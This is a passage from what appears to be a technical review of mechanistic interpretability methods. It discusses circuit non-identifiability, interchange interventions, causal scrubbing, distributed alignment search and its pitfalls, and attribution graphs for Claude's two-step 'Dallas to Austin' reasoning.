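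To test a circuit, a researcher could repeat the whole search on n networks with fresh random weights and count the number, b, that yield a circuit at least as small and as accurate as the original. The probability of such a result by chance can then be estimated as (1 + b)/(1 + n), the formula used earlier for control sets. Twenty random networks would be a reasonable start. Similarly, running *ConceptFlow*'s method on an untrained network would show how many conceptual pathways it reports when there are no learned concepts to connect.

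Beating a random network is a weak test of a circuit, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Passing it shows that the circuit depends on something the network learned, but several incompatible circuits could all pass.

### Many circuits for one task

Suppose a network performs a task in three steps and has two interchangeable parts for each step. It works as long as one part remains at every step, so 27 sets of parts are sufficient, and eight of these are minimal. With six steps and four parts for each, there are over 11 million sufficient sets and 4,096 minimal ones. Tests of sufficiency and minimality therefore cannot single out one of the minimal sets as the circuit.

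The meaning of a single circuit can also be ambiguous. Consider a network that outputs yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit adds the inputs, giving 0, 1 or 2. Another is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts twice the second unit from the first and outputs yes if the result is positive. We could describe this as counting the inputs and correcting for the case of two. We could also say that the first unit detects "at least one", the second detects "both", and the network outputs yes for "at least one but not both". The two descriptions predict the same output for every combination of values that the units can take, so even patching cannot show which is right.

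Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, showed that this problem is widespread in small trained networks. They trained networks on logical functions like this one and kept the networks small enough to check every possible explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the study found several error-free circuits, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the causal structure of the same network. The number of explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that such exhaustive searches also found many incompatible explanations of random networks.

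Larger models also yield different circuits for the same task. In Li and Subramani's study, the circuits found by two discovery methods had an overlap of only 0.23. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it seems, because different circuits can carry out the same computation.

They studied a copying task in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt listed sixteen words and then repeated the first five, and the model had to produce the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. The task was the same in every band, so any difference between circuits had to come from the words. An automatic method removed connections whenever this barely changed the model's output. They ran it on three new samples of words for each of the five conditions in each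 model, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits for different bands shared about 54% of their edges, and circuits for two samples from the same band shared about 56%. Nearly all of the variation therefore came from the sampling and the search, rather than from differences in how the model copies rare and common words.

To see what the remaining differences do, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If these extra edges were specialised, they should mainly help with words from their own band. The researchers measured

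$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on its own condition}}$$

The measure, on which 1 means no specialisation, ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, while adding the same number of random edges had almost no effect. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable, though such swaps can also succeed in random networks.

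A negative result like this means little if the test can't detect a real difference. To check that it could, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablation had shown that the two rules used different parts of these models, and the test detected the difference.

The study gives good reason not to infer two mechanisms from two circuits that look different, but it only partly resolves the concern about identifiability. Good transfer shows that the circuits perform alike on the other words, but two different methods of copying would also transfer well if both worked. The study also does not establish which description of a single circuit is right, and it may have missed differences within a component or between positions in the text.

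Rival circuits can also use different mechanisms. Drori's pronoun circuits all came from one model, one method and one set of sentences, but some followed the first name in the sentence and others the second. Running them on sentences with two names of the same gender revealed the difference. Researchers should therefore repeat the search several times and compare each circuit with the full model on inputs that the search did not use, chosen so that plausible rival mechanisms would give different answers. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points in their study. This helps when the runs differ by chance, but it preserves a wrong solution if most runs find the same one, as could happen with the pronouns.

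## Testing what information the pathways carry

Even a pathway that is both selective and sufficient may not carry the values described in its explanation. Removing the pathway shows only that the network depended on something in it. In the adding network, pruning could not distinguish "the total" from "ten minus the second number", but patching in a known value could, because the two explanations predicted different answers.

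### Swapping in a value from another input

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a general method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They write the explanation as a causal model, a short algorithm with named intermediate values. Then they run the network on one input, the source, and copy the activations at a chosen location into a run on another input, the base. This is an interchange intervention, a form of patching in which the causal model predicts the output beforehand.

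For example, a network might add three numbers from 0 to 9, and the proposed explanation might be that it adds the first two at one location and then adds the third. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. In the source input (4, 5, 6), the first two numbers add up to 9. If the location carries the sum of the first two numbers, copying its activations from the source run into the base run must change the output to 12, which is 9 plus the 3 from the base input.

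Zeroing the location would have made nearly every answer wrong, but many other explanations also predict that result. The table compares five of these explanations, assuming that the network stores each number as an activation whose size equals that number.

| What the location carries | Accuracy after zeroing | Answer with (4, 5, 6) as source | Answer with (4, 6, 9) as source |
|---|---|---|---|
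| First number only | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| First plus second | 1% | 12 | 13 |
| First plus third | 1% | 12 | 15 |
| Second plus third | 1% | 12 | 16 |
| All three | 0.1% | 15 | 19 |

One swap may not be enough either. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping a location that carried the sum of two of the numbers would give 12, whichever two they were. The source (4, 6, 9) would give a different output under each of the five explanations. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs.

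The wrong answers after zeroing also contain some information. On (1, 2, 3), the answer would be 3, 2 or 1, depending on which two numbers the zeroed sum included. But to interpret the answer, a researcher has to know that zero activity stands for the number 0. If zero activity stood for a sum of 9, zeroing would give 12, as the first swap did.

In symbols, let N be the network, L the location, C the causal model and V the intermediate value that L is supposed to carry. The test is whether

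$$N^{L\leftarrow s}(b) = C^{V\leftarrow s}(b)$$

for every base b and source s, where the superscript means that L or V takes the value it has on s. If the equation also holds for the other intermediate values, C is a causal abstraction of N.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a compact version of the full definition of constructive causal abstraction. An alignment sorts the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable in the causal model and one for the leftovers. It also has a rule for translating the activations in each of the other groups into the value of the matching variable. The causal model is a constructive causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the causal model.

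Trained networks rarely match a causal model on every pair, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of a set of pairs P on which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[N^{L\leftarrow s}(b)=C^{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

The later paper *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalises the theory and uses this score to measure how close an abstraction comes to holding.

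The score needs a baseline because a location that does nothing still passes whenever the swap should leave the answer unchanged. In the three-number network, this happens on 6.7% of random pairs, because the first two numbers have the same sum in both inputs. In a task with two equally common answers, it can happen on half of the pairs. These pairs are still useful because they can reveal information the location shouldn't carry. For example, if the source is (1, 2, 9), the answer should stay at 6, and any other answer means that the location also carries information about the third number.

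This kind of test would suit *ConceptFlow*'s digit network. Suppose a pathway is thought to carry "cornered shape" towards "digit 7". Copying its activations from an image of a 7 into the network as it processes a 0 should push the answer towards "odd". If the pathway carries only the cornered shape, copying them from an equally cornered 4 should also push the answer towards "odd". If the 4's activations push it towards "even" instead, the pathway carries something closer to the digit's identity, which pruning could not reveal.

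### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation in the opposite way, by making swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. In the three-number network, the location for the first sum can take its activations from (0, 3, 8), because 0 + 3 equals 1 + 2. The answer on (1, 2, 3) should still be 6.

The method starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that the explanation names, it picks a random input that agrees with the current one on the value the part is supposed to carry. It then treats the new input as the current one and repeats the step for the parts that feed into this part. Parts that the explanation leaves out receive activations from random inputs. A single run therefore makes all these replacements at once, and the result is one score for the whole explanation:

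$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Each L is a loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss to what the model would get with randomly shuffled labels.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. In their explanation, three attention heads send the needed information directly to the output. Two check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero.

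They then added two claims about where these heads get their information. The first was that the pair of heads relies on the first symbol and on the proportion of opening brackets, which an earlier head computes. The second was that the remaining head relies on whether the depth is negative at each position. The explanation recovered 88% of performance with only the first claim added, 84% with only the second, and 72% with both. A more detailed explanation allows more replacements (a run of the full version combined up to 51 inputs), so it has more chances to fail. The team concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways.

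The 72% score is not the share of the mechanism that the explanation gets right. The intact model's loss was 0.0003. If shuffling the labels gave a loss of 4, for example, a score of 72% would mean a loss of about 1.1, thousands of times the intact model's. One member of the team later admitted to being "pretty confused" about how to interpret such numbers.

Changes in the score can also mislead. When Redwood Research studied how a two-layer model continues repeated sequences, a simple explanation recovered 35% of performance and a revised one recovered 86%. Some of the revisions let information flow along additional routes, so part of the improvement may have come from ruling out fewer routes rather than from describing the mechanism better.

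Several kinds of wrong explanation can pass:

- **Too much content.** Suppose a location keeps only the sum of two numbers, but the explanation claims that it carries both numbers separately. The method then swaps only between inputs that share both numbers, which does no harm.
- **Features that coincide.** If every cornered digit in the data is also odd, the method cannot tell a detector of corners from a detector of odd digits. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which no one can separate without examples in which one changes and the other doesn't.
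- **Missing opposition.** Leaving out parts that hold the model back can raise the score, as it did for the two-names circuit, and this gain can hide whatever else the explanation has left out.
- **Noise that scrubbing reduces.** Suppose two terms each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their sum has a variance of 3.6, but only 2 if the method draws them from unrelated inputs. If this variation is just interference, the scrubbed model can perform better than it should.

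As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add details to the explanation, choosing those that most change the scrubbed model's behaviour. An explanation that omits something important should then lose its good score. This resembles choosing the most damaging subsets in a sufficiency test and would require a similarly large search.

### The dispute over dormant routes

The swaps described above replace the activity of whole parts. But a network often spreads one value over many units that also hold other values, so researchers may want to swap only one direction in the space of activations. If v is a direction of length 1, and h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, the patched activations are

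$$h' = h_b + \big(v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b\big)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs that the causal model predicts.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a direction can succeed in an unexpected way. Their toy network takes a number x and has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third unit appears to carry x to the output.

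Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with a base of 3 and a source of 7, changes the activations from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, so the direction passes the test even though the third unit is unchanged. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and uses it to activate the dormant one. Copying the first two units in full gives (7, 0, 3) and leaves the output at 3.

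They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the two-names task, which requires information about which name came first. They used DAS to learn one direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the share of the right name's lead over the wrong name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

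| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on activity that cannot reach the output by itself. Such activity is easy to find because at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions don't affect what it writes to the residual stream. The effect of the residual-stream direction hardly depended on its disconnected part. This direction was also similar to the one that most strongly shifts the attention of the heads that copy the name. Makelov and colleagues therefore regard the residual-stream direction as a genuine success for the method.

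The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the MLP result. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

Wu and colleagues (2024) disputed the conclusion. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions does not make an intervention illusory. The toy network partly supports their argument. On an ordinary input, the direction v contributes x to the output, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and the third unit contributes x. These contributions sum to x, the right answer, so the network can be described exactly by saying that v carries x and another direction cancels it. Makelov and colleagues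 acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. But they consider it implausible that so many MLP layers in a real model would contain signals that cancel perfectly.

The dispute matters less for claims about pathways made of whole parts. Swapping the entire MLP layer did not transfer the order of the names, so the layer as a whole does not pass on that order in a way that determines the answer. Signals inside the layer may still cancel each other out, as many paths did in Liu and colleagues' digit network. A successful swap is not enough to settle a claim about a single direction.

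### When the map does the work

A direction is one simple way to translate a network's activations into the variables of an algorithm. More generally, researchers use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and then convert the result back. The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be simple.

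Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom can make the test empty. With no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- at every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output
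- the network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

These conditions are not very demanding. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate value and, after the swap, set activations that make the network give the required answer. The map then does the calculation, and the network only has to produce the output.

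The experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a version of the two-names task. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, interchange accuracy was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. The researchers could also match the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start of training.

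Swaps that use no fitted map avoid this problem. If a pathway consists of whole heads or filters, the researcher copies their activations unchanged, so there is no map that could learn the algorithm instead of the network. But the test may fail even when the value is present, because the same units also carry other information. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, unfitted coordinates generally gave the lowest scores.

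### Restricting the map

The usual compromise is to require φ to be linear, which excludes the elaborate lookup that the proof relies on. This restriction also makes sense given how networks are built, because a unit starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and can directly extract a value that lies along a direction. If φ needs non-linear calculations to recover a value, the network may never do those calculations itself.

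The evidence that networks store their values linearly is substantial but incomplete. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers had found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks but knew of none for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues see stronger evidence for non-linear encoding. They also point out that a test that assumes linear representations cannot show whether that assumption is true. The choice between a linear and a non-linear map therefore has to rest on other evidence about the network. If a linear map fails to find a value, the network may lack that value or store it in another form.

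Another safeguard is to test on new inputs, which should expose a map that has memorised its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, their non-linear maps failed. But the maps worked in the main experiments, which also used held-out data, so the test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in the features that a map might memorise. Even this may not be enough, since the illusory MLP direction worked with new names and templates.

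Simplicity is harder to define. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps came to fit the largest Pythia model as its training progressed, whereas the eight-layer map fitted it throughout. A simple map's score therefore depends more on what the model has learned than a complicated map's score does. Comparing simple and complicated maps on trained and untrained copies of a model would show how much the map itself contributes to the score, but there is no accepted limit on how complicated a map can be. Researchers can at least choose a limit before seeing the results. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes such a limit in its definition of a representation, allowing only linear maps that do not increase the length of any vector.

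### Spurious features in linear maps

Limits of this kind matter because a linear map can connect two things that the network keeps apart. *Parasite Features* gives the example of a language model that is supposed to use a singular verb after "the man" and a plural verb after "the woman". No competent model of English does this, but its activations may separate men from women along one direction, while another direction affects whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can then connect the two directions.

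A linear map can make gender appear to control whether a verb is plural. Let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let n be −1 in both sentences, where a positive n produces a plural verb. Suppose the map's new coordinates are g and n − g. The sentence about the man becomes (−1, 0), and the one about the woman becomes (1, −2). Replacing the man's first coordinate with the woman's gives (1, 0), which converts back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the model now produces a plural verb. The verb changes only because converting back adds g to the second coordinate to get n.

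Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one if the inputs form tight enough groups and the network has one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. Maps that only rotate the activations can also create parasite features, under stricter conditions. The researchers produced the gender effect in Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by a linear map of only two coordinates.

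The second case is more worrying because the explanation was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and the explanation, proposed in a benchmark, was that it computes whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If so, swapping "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not produce this change, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

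An ablation tested whether the model's accuracy depended on the two dimensions that the map had found, which the swap could not do. Removing them lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.12% on average, with a reported spread of 0.13. The two dimensions could therefore control the answer even though accuracy hardly depended on them. The difference from the random pairs is about 2.5 times the spread, so they may make a small contribution, and other parts of the model could hide a larger one by compensating for their removal. The same difference between inputs could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which a carry would never do, so the carry explanation is still less convincing.

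The position of the unpatched inputs also helps identify parasite features. In tests of real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. With parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

### Comparing a part with the whole

DAS can also exaggerate an effect because of how it learns. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare swapping each learned direction with swapping the entire state at the same place. The full swap involves no learning, so it shows what the network itself passes on there.

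If Δ is the difference between the source and base states, w is the output's sensitivity to the state, and the P_i pick out perpendicular parts that together make up the whole, then for small changes

$$\text{effect of the whole} \approx w^\top\Delta = \sum_i w^\top P_i\Delta \approx \text{sum of the effects of the parts}$$

One part's effect can therefore exceed the total effect only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, where the relation is exact, swapping 7 into 3 has effects of +4, −4 and +4 along the three directions described above, and +4 overall.

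The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, so DAS tends to find parts of the state whose effects the rest of the state would normally offset. When the task was to judge film reviews, a direction learned just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of changing the whole input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect of changing the whole input. Inside the networks, the usual objective also produced effects at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

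This could explain why even the successful residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small removed 140.7% of the right name's lead, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. Interchange accuracy can fail to show such an excess because it measures only whether the answer changes.

A whole-state swap at only one token position can miss information that the network carries at other positions. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's film example, the two reviews differed in an adjective and a verb. Swapping the state at either word alone in an early layer moved the answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer, because the state at the other word still came from the original review. A small effect at one position may therefore mean that the network carries the value at several, which a researcher can check by swapping those positions together.

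## Deciding whether the pathways are the reasoning or something it depends on

A successful swap shows that a pathway carries a value the model can use, but the claim that the pathways are the reasoning also requires them to be part of the process that produces the answer. Stopping a person's heart would also stop her mental arithmetic, but the heart is only a background condition for arithmetic. Philosophers of science call a part constitutively relevant to an activity if it is one of the working parts of the mechanism that carries out the activity.

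In the best-known case in language models, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital, and an identity claim would be that the model does the same.

### Testing in both directions

Carl Craver (2007), in *Explaining the Brain*, proposed a test for constitutive relevance called mutual manipulability. If X is a part of a system, X is relevant to something the system does when

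- some intervention on X changes what the system does, and
- some intervention on what the system does changes X.

Neuroscientists damage or stimulate a brain region and observe the effect on behaviour, and they also record from the region while the subject performs a task. Pruning is only the first kind of experiment, so it cannot show whether the pruned pathways carry out the reasoning or only support it, as the heart supports the brain.

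Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter (2016) objected to the second half of the test. In the theory of causation that Craver relied on, an ideal intervention on A to test its effect on B may change B only through A. But a system's behavior consists of the activity of its parts, so any intervention that changes the behavior also directly changes some part. The change in the part is therefore not an effect of the change in the behavior. They call interventions that change both at once in this way fat-handed.

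Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich (2021) accepted that experimenters do not literally intervene on the mechanism as a whole. Researchers change the conditions that start the mechanism when they set a task, and measure its result when they observe behaviour. The working parts are those that lie causally between those conditions and the result. On this account, the two experiments have to match, in that the change the task produces in a part should be the kind of change that alters the result when imposed on that part.

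The revised test suits neural networks well because a researcher can set or record the input, the pathway and the output separately and exactly. The original objection still applies to attempts to switch "reasoning" on and off as a whole. For example, asking a model to think step by step changes the prompt, which changes many activations that merely reflect the new words, so the parts that become more active may have nothing to do with reasoning.

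### Changing the city and changing the pathway

A researcher can apply the test to the Dallas question by changing the city to see how the pathway's activity changes, then altering the pathway and checking whether the answer changes.

| Part of the network | Changes when Oakland replaces Dallas | Changes the answer when altered | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that carry the state to later layers | Yes | Yes | Working part |
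| A constant that later layers rely on | No | Yes | Background condition |
| Units that register the state but affect nothing later | Yes | No | By-product |

The constant that the super weight sustains in Llama-7B belongs in the second row. A successful probe may have found something in the third.

The first direction of the test is easy to pass if any change counts, since almost every activation shifts slightly when the prompt changes. Replacing Dallas with Houston is a useful control because both cities are in Texas. A pathway that carries the state should barely change with Houston but change considerably with Oakland, which is in California. Copying the pathway's activations from the Oakland prompt into the model's run on the Dallas prompt should then produce "Sacramento".

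Units that carry the final answer would also pass this test, because the answer, like the state, stays the same for Houston and changes for Oakland. To separate the state from the answer, the researcher can take the activations from a different question, such as "the largest city in the state containing Oakland". The Dallas prompt should then produce "Sacramento" if the pathway carries the state, or "Los Angeles" if it carries the answer.

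To apply the test, researchers must also say where the reasoning starts and ends. Units that recognise "Dallas" as a city lie between the printed question and the answer, so they are working parts of answering the question. But if the claim is only about getting from a recognised city to a capital, those units come before the process starts. A part can also belong to a mechanism but fail the second direction because it has a backup, as either route in the dog network does.

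In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether models complete prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" by recalling the unnamed "bridge entity", here Stevie Wonder, and using it to answer. They first checked whether a model internally recalled the bridge entity more strongly when the prompt described it than when the prompt described someone else. They then checked whether strengthening this recall made the model's answer more consistent with the one it gave when asked about Stevie Wonder by name. They found substantial evidence for the first effect but only moderate evidence on average for the second, and the evidence varied greatly between types of question. A model may therefore recall the bridge entity without relying on it much for the answer.

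### Why the final answer is too coarse

Most pruning studies measure only whether the final answer is right. Accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning because a model can reach the right answer by another route, or reason correctly and fail at the last step. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might answer "Austin" because the two names often appear together in text, without using Texas at all.

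Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, acknowledge both problems in their method. Causal Attribution Pruning switches off each attention head in turn and scores it by the average rise in the model's prediction error on a set of reasoning problems. It then multiplies the size of each weight by a factor based on these scores and prunes the weights with the lowest products. The pruned model writes out its reasoning but is scored only on a final line in a fixed format. Sheth and colleagues concede that a correct answer could come from degraded reasoning or a shortcut, and that sound reasoning could go unrecorded if the model doesn't present its answer properly.

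Their results contain likely examples. With half its weights pruned by this method, Llama 3 8B scored 6.9% on StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of its outputs probably contained no answer that could be scored. The model's perplexity had also risen from 6 to 428, which makes this more likely. The 6.9% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which reasoning steps survived.

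Accuracy also sometimes rose as pruning increased. With Wanda, an older method that ranks weights by their size and the size of their inputs, the same model scored 59.5% on mathematical word problems after losing 10% of its weights and 72.1% after losing 20%. The second cut is unlikely to have restored reasoning that the first had destroyed. The difference may come from the format of the answers or from noise.

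Sheth and colleagues also recommend checking whether the written reasoning has all the necessary steps, whether each step follows from the last, what kinds of error it contains, and whether the model writes fewer steps after pruning. These checks would distinguish a failed calculation from a badly formatted answer. But the written steps, like the answer, are output, and a model can write a good argument that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

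When the answer is a single word, the particular mistake can be more informative than the fact that the model made one. *ADAG* (2026), which automatically groups and labels the parts of a circuit, tested the Dallas question on Llama 3.1 8B by steering each group of parts:

| Group steered | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| "Western state capitals" | Austin 96.5%, Texas 1.4% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
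| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |

Steering the second group made the model answer incorrectly, and its error suggests that it had found the state but failed to go on to the capital. Steering the third group left the answer correct but cut the probability of "Austin" by almost half. The probabilities show that both groups matter and that they probably contribute to different steps. Accuracy alone would suggest that only the second group matters.

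### How an attribution graph is built

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) studies Haiku with attribution graphs, which show how the parts of a model influence one another on a single prompt. Single neurons may respond to many unrelated things, which would make a graph of Haiku's own neurons hard to read. Anthropic therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the MLP blocks. It has 30 million units called features, and only a few are active at a time. People can often label a feature with a concept such as "Texas".

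A feature reads from the residual stream in one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP blocks in that layer and all later ones. The real output of the block in layer ℓ is then

$$m_\ell = \sum_{k\le\ell} W_{k\to\ell}\,a_k + e_\ell$$

where a_k lists the activations of the features in layer k, the W terms are learned weights, and e_ℓ is the error, which is whatever the features fail to reproduce.

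The graph describes a replacement model, in which features replace the MLP blocks. For each prompt, Anthropic adds back the features' errors in reproducing the MLP outputs, and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from Haiku's run. These steps guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

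Fixing these values also makes every link between features linear. The influence of feature s on feature t is a_s w_st, the activation of s multiplied by the total weight of the routes from s to t. A feature's input is the sum of all the influences on it, including those from errors. Researchers remove the weakest nodes and links, then group related features by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas question, one route goes from "Dallas" through "Texas" to features that promote "Austin". Another goes from "capital" to features that promote the name of some capital. A direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" also bypasses Texas, so the graph indicates that Haiku combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

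### Replacing Texas with California

The graph is a hypothesis about Haiku, and Anthropic tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features that promote capitals largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it give answers that were not capitals. A loss of accuracy alone would not have distinguished these two effects.

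The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Features for Georgia changed it to "Atlanta", and similar swaps worked for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire. Like the interchange interventions described earlier, each swap had a specific predicted outcome. If the "Texas" features had merely kept the model working, replacing them should not have produced the capital of the new place.

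The objection that training created the effect also applies less to the swaps than to distributed alignment search, because Anthropic trained the transcoder only to reproduce the MLP blocks' output with few active features. However, some swaps, especially those to places outside the United States, required much stronger activations than others. Unusually strong activations may change an answer in ways that the model's ordinary processing does not.

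Later work suggests that the middle step also occurs in other models and on other questions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that an automated search found a group of features for the state or country in 97 of 100 similar questions. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it, even on questions the model initially got wrong. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 4B, replacing "Texas" with "California" at the word "Dallas" again produced "Sacramento". At the last word of the prompt, "Texas" became readable in layer 23 and "Austin" only in layer 26, as one would expect if the model finds the state first. But another version of the swap made the model name a state instead of a capital, so the result depends on how the researcher makes the swap.

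The evidence supports the six claims to different degrees:

| Claim | Evidence from the Dallas question |
|---|---|
| Association | Supported: the active state features vary with the city |
| Importance | Supported: suppressing features on the route changes the answer |
| Selectivity | Partly supported: different groups cause different errors, but this requires matched control sets and other tasks |
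| Sufficiency | Not established: the swaps relied on the rest of the model |
| Content | Well supported: new state features lead to the predicted capitals |
| Identity | Not established: Haiku also has a shortcut, and the graph omits part of the computation |

We can therefore reasonably conclude that Haiku represents the state and uses it to find the capital, but not that this graph is how Haiku answers the question.

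### What the graph leaves out

Anthropic's researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in these cases, the researchers say, the explanation captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas case shows that a model can reason in two steps internally, but not how often it does so.

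The errors are a second gap. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives a total input of 10, with 6 from labelled features and 4 from errors. The sum is exact, but no one has explained where 40% of the input comes from or what it represents. The unexplained part might consist of many minor details, or it might include another route to the answer. Chris Olah of Anthropic, who helped found this line of research, has suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (Hyperdimensional, *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

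The graph also takes attention patterns as given. It shows that a head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". On a question where the difficult step is choosing the right word to attend to, the graph could omit most of the reasoning.

The replacement model may also compute the original model's output in a different way. Suppose that in the original model, one layer turns "Dallas" into "Texas" and a later layer turns "Texas" into "Austin". A transcoder feature can read "Dallas" in an early layer and write directly to the later one. It might learn to write "Austin" there, which would reproduce the output of the MLP blocks without the middle step. The graph would then contain a shortcut that the original model does not have. Conversely, the features could show a series of steps where the original model does everything at once.

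Interventions on the original model help detect such errors. If the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" is an artefact of the transcoder, suppressing the "Texas" features in Haiku should lower the probability of "Austin" more than the graph predicts. Each intervention checks only one link, and several different graphs could still pass the same checks, as competing circuits do.

### Whether legible parts give a complete picture

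These gaps arise partly because the graph describes substitute features. If researchers could read a model's own neurons, they would not need a replacement model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that they mostly can. Cammarata had earlier helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

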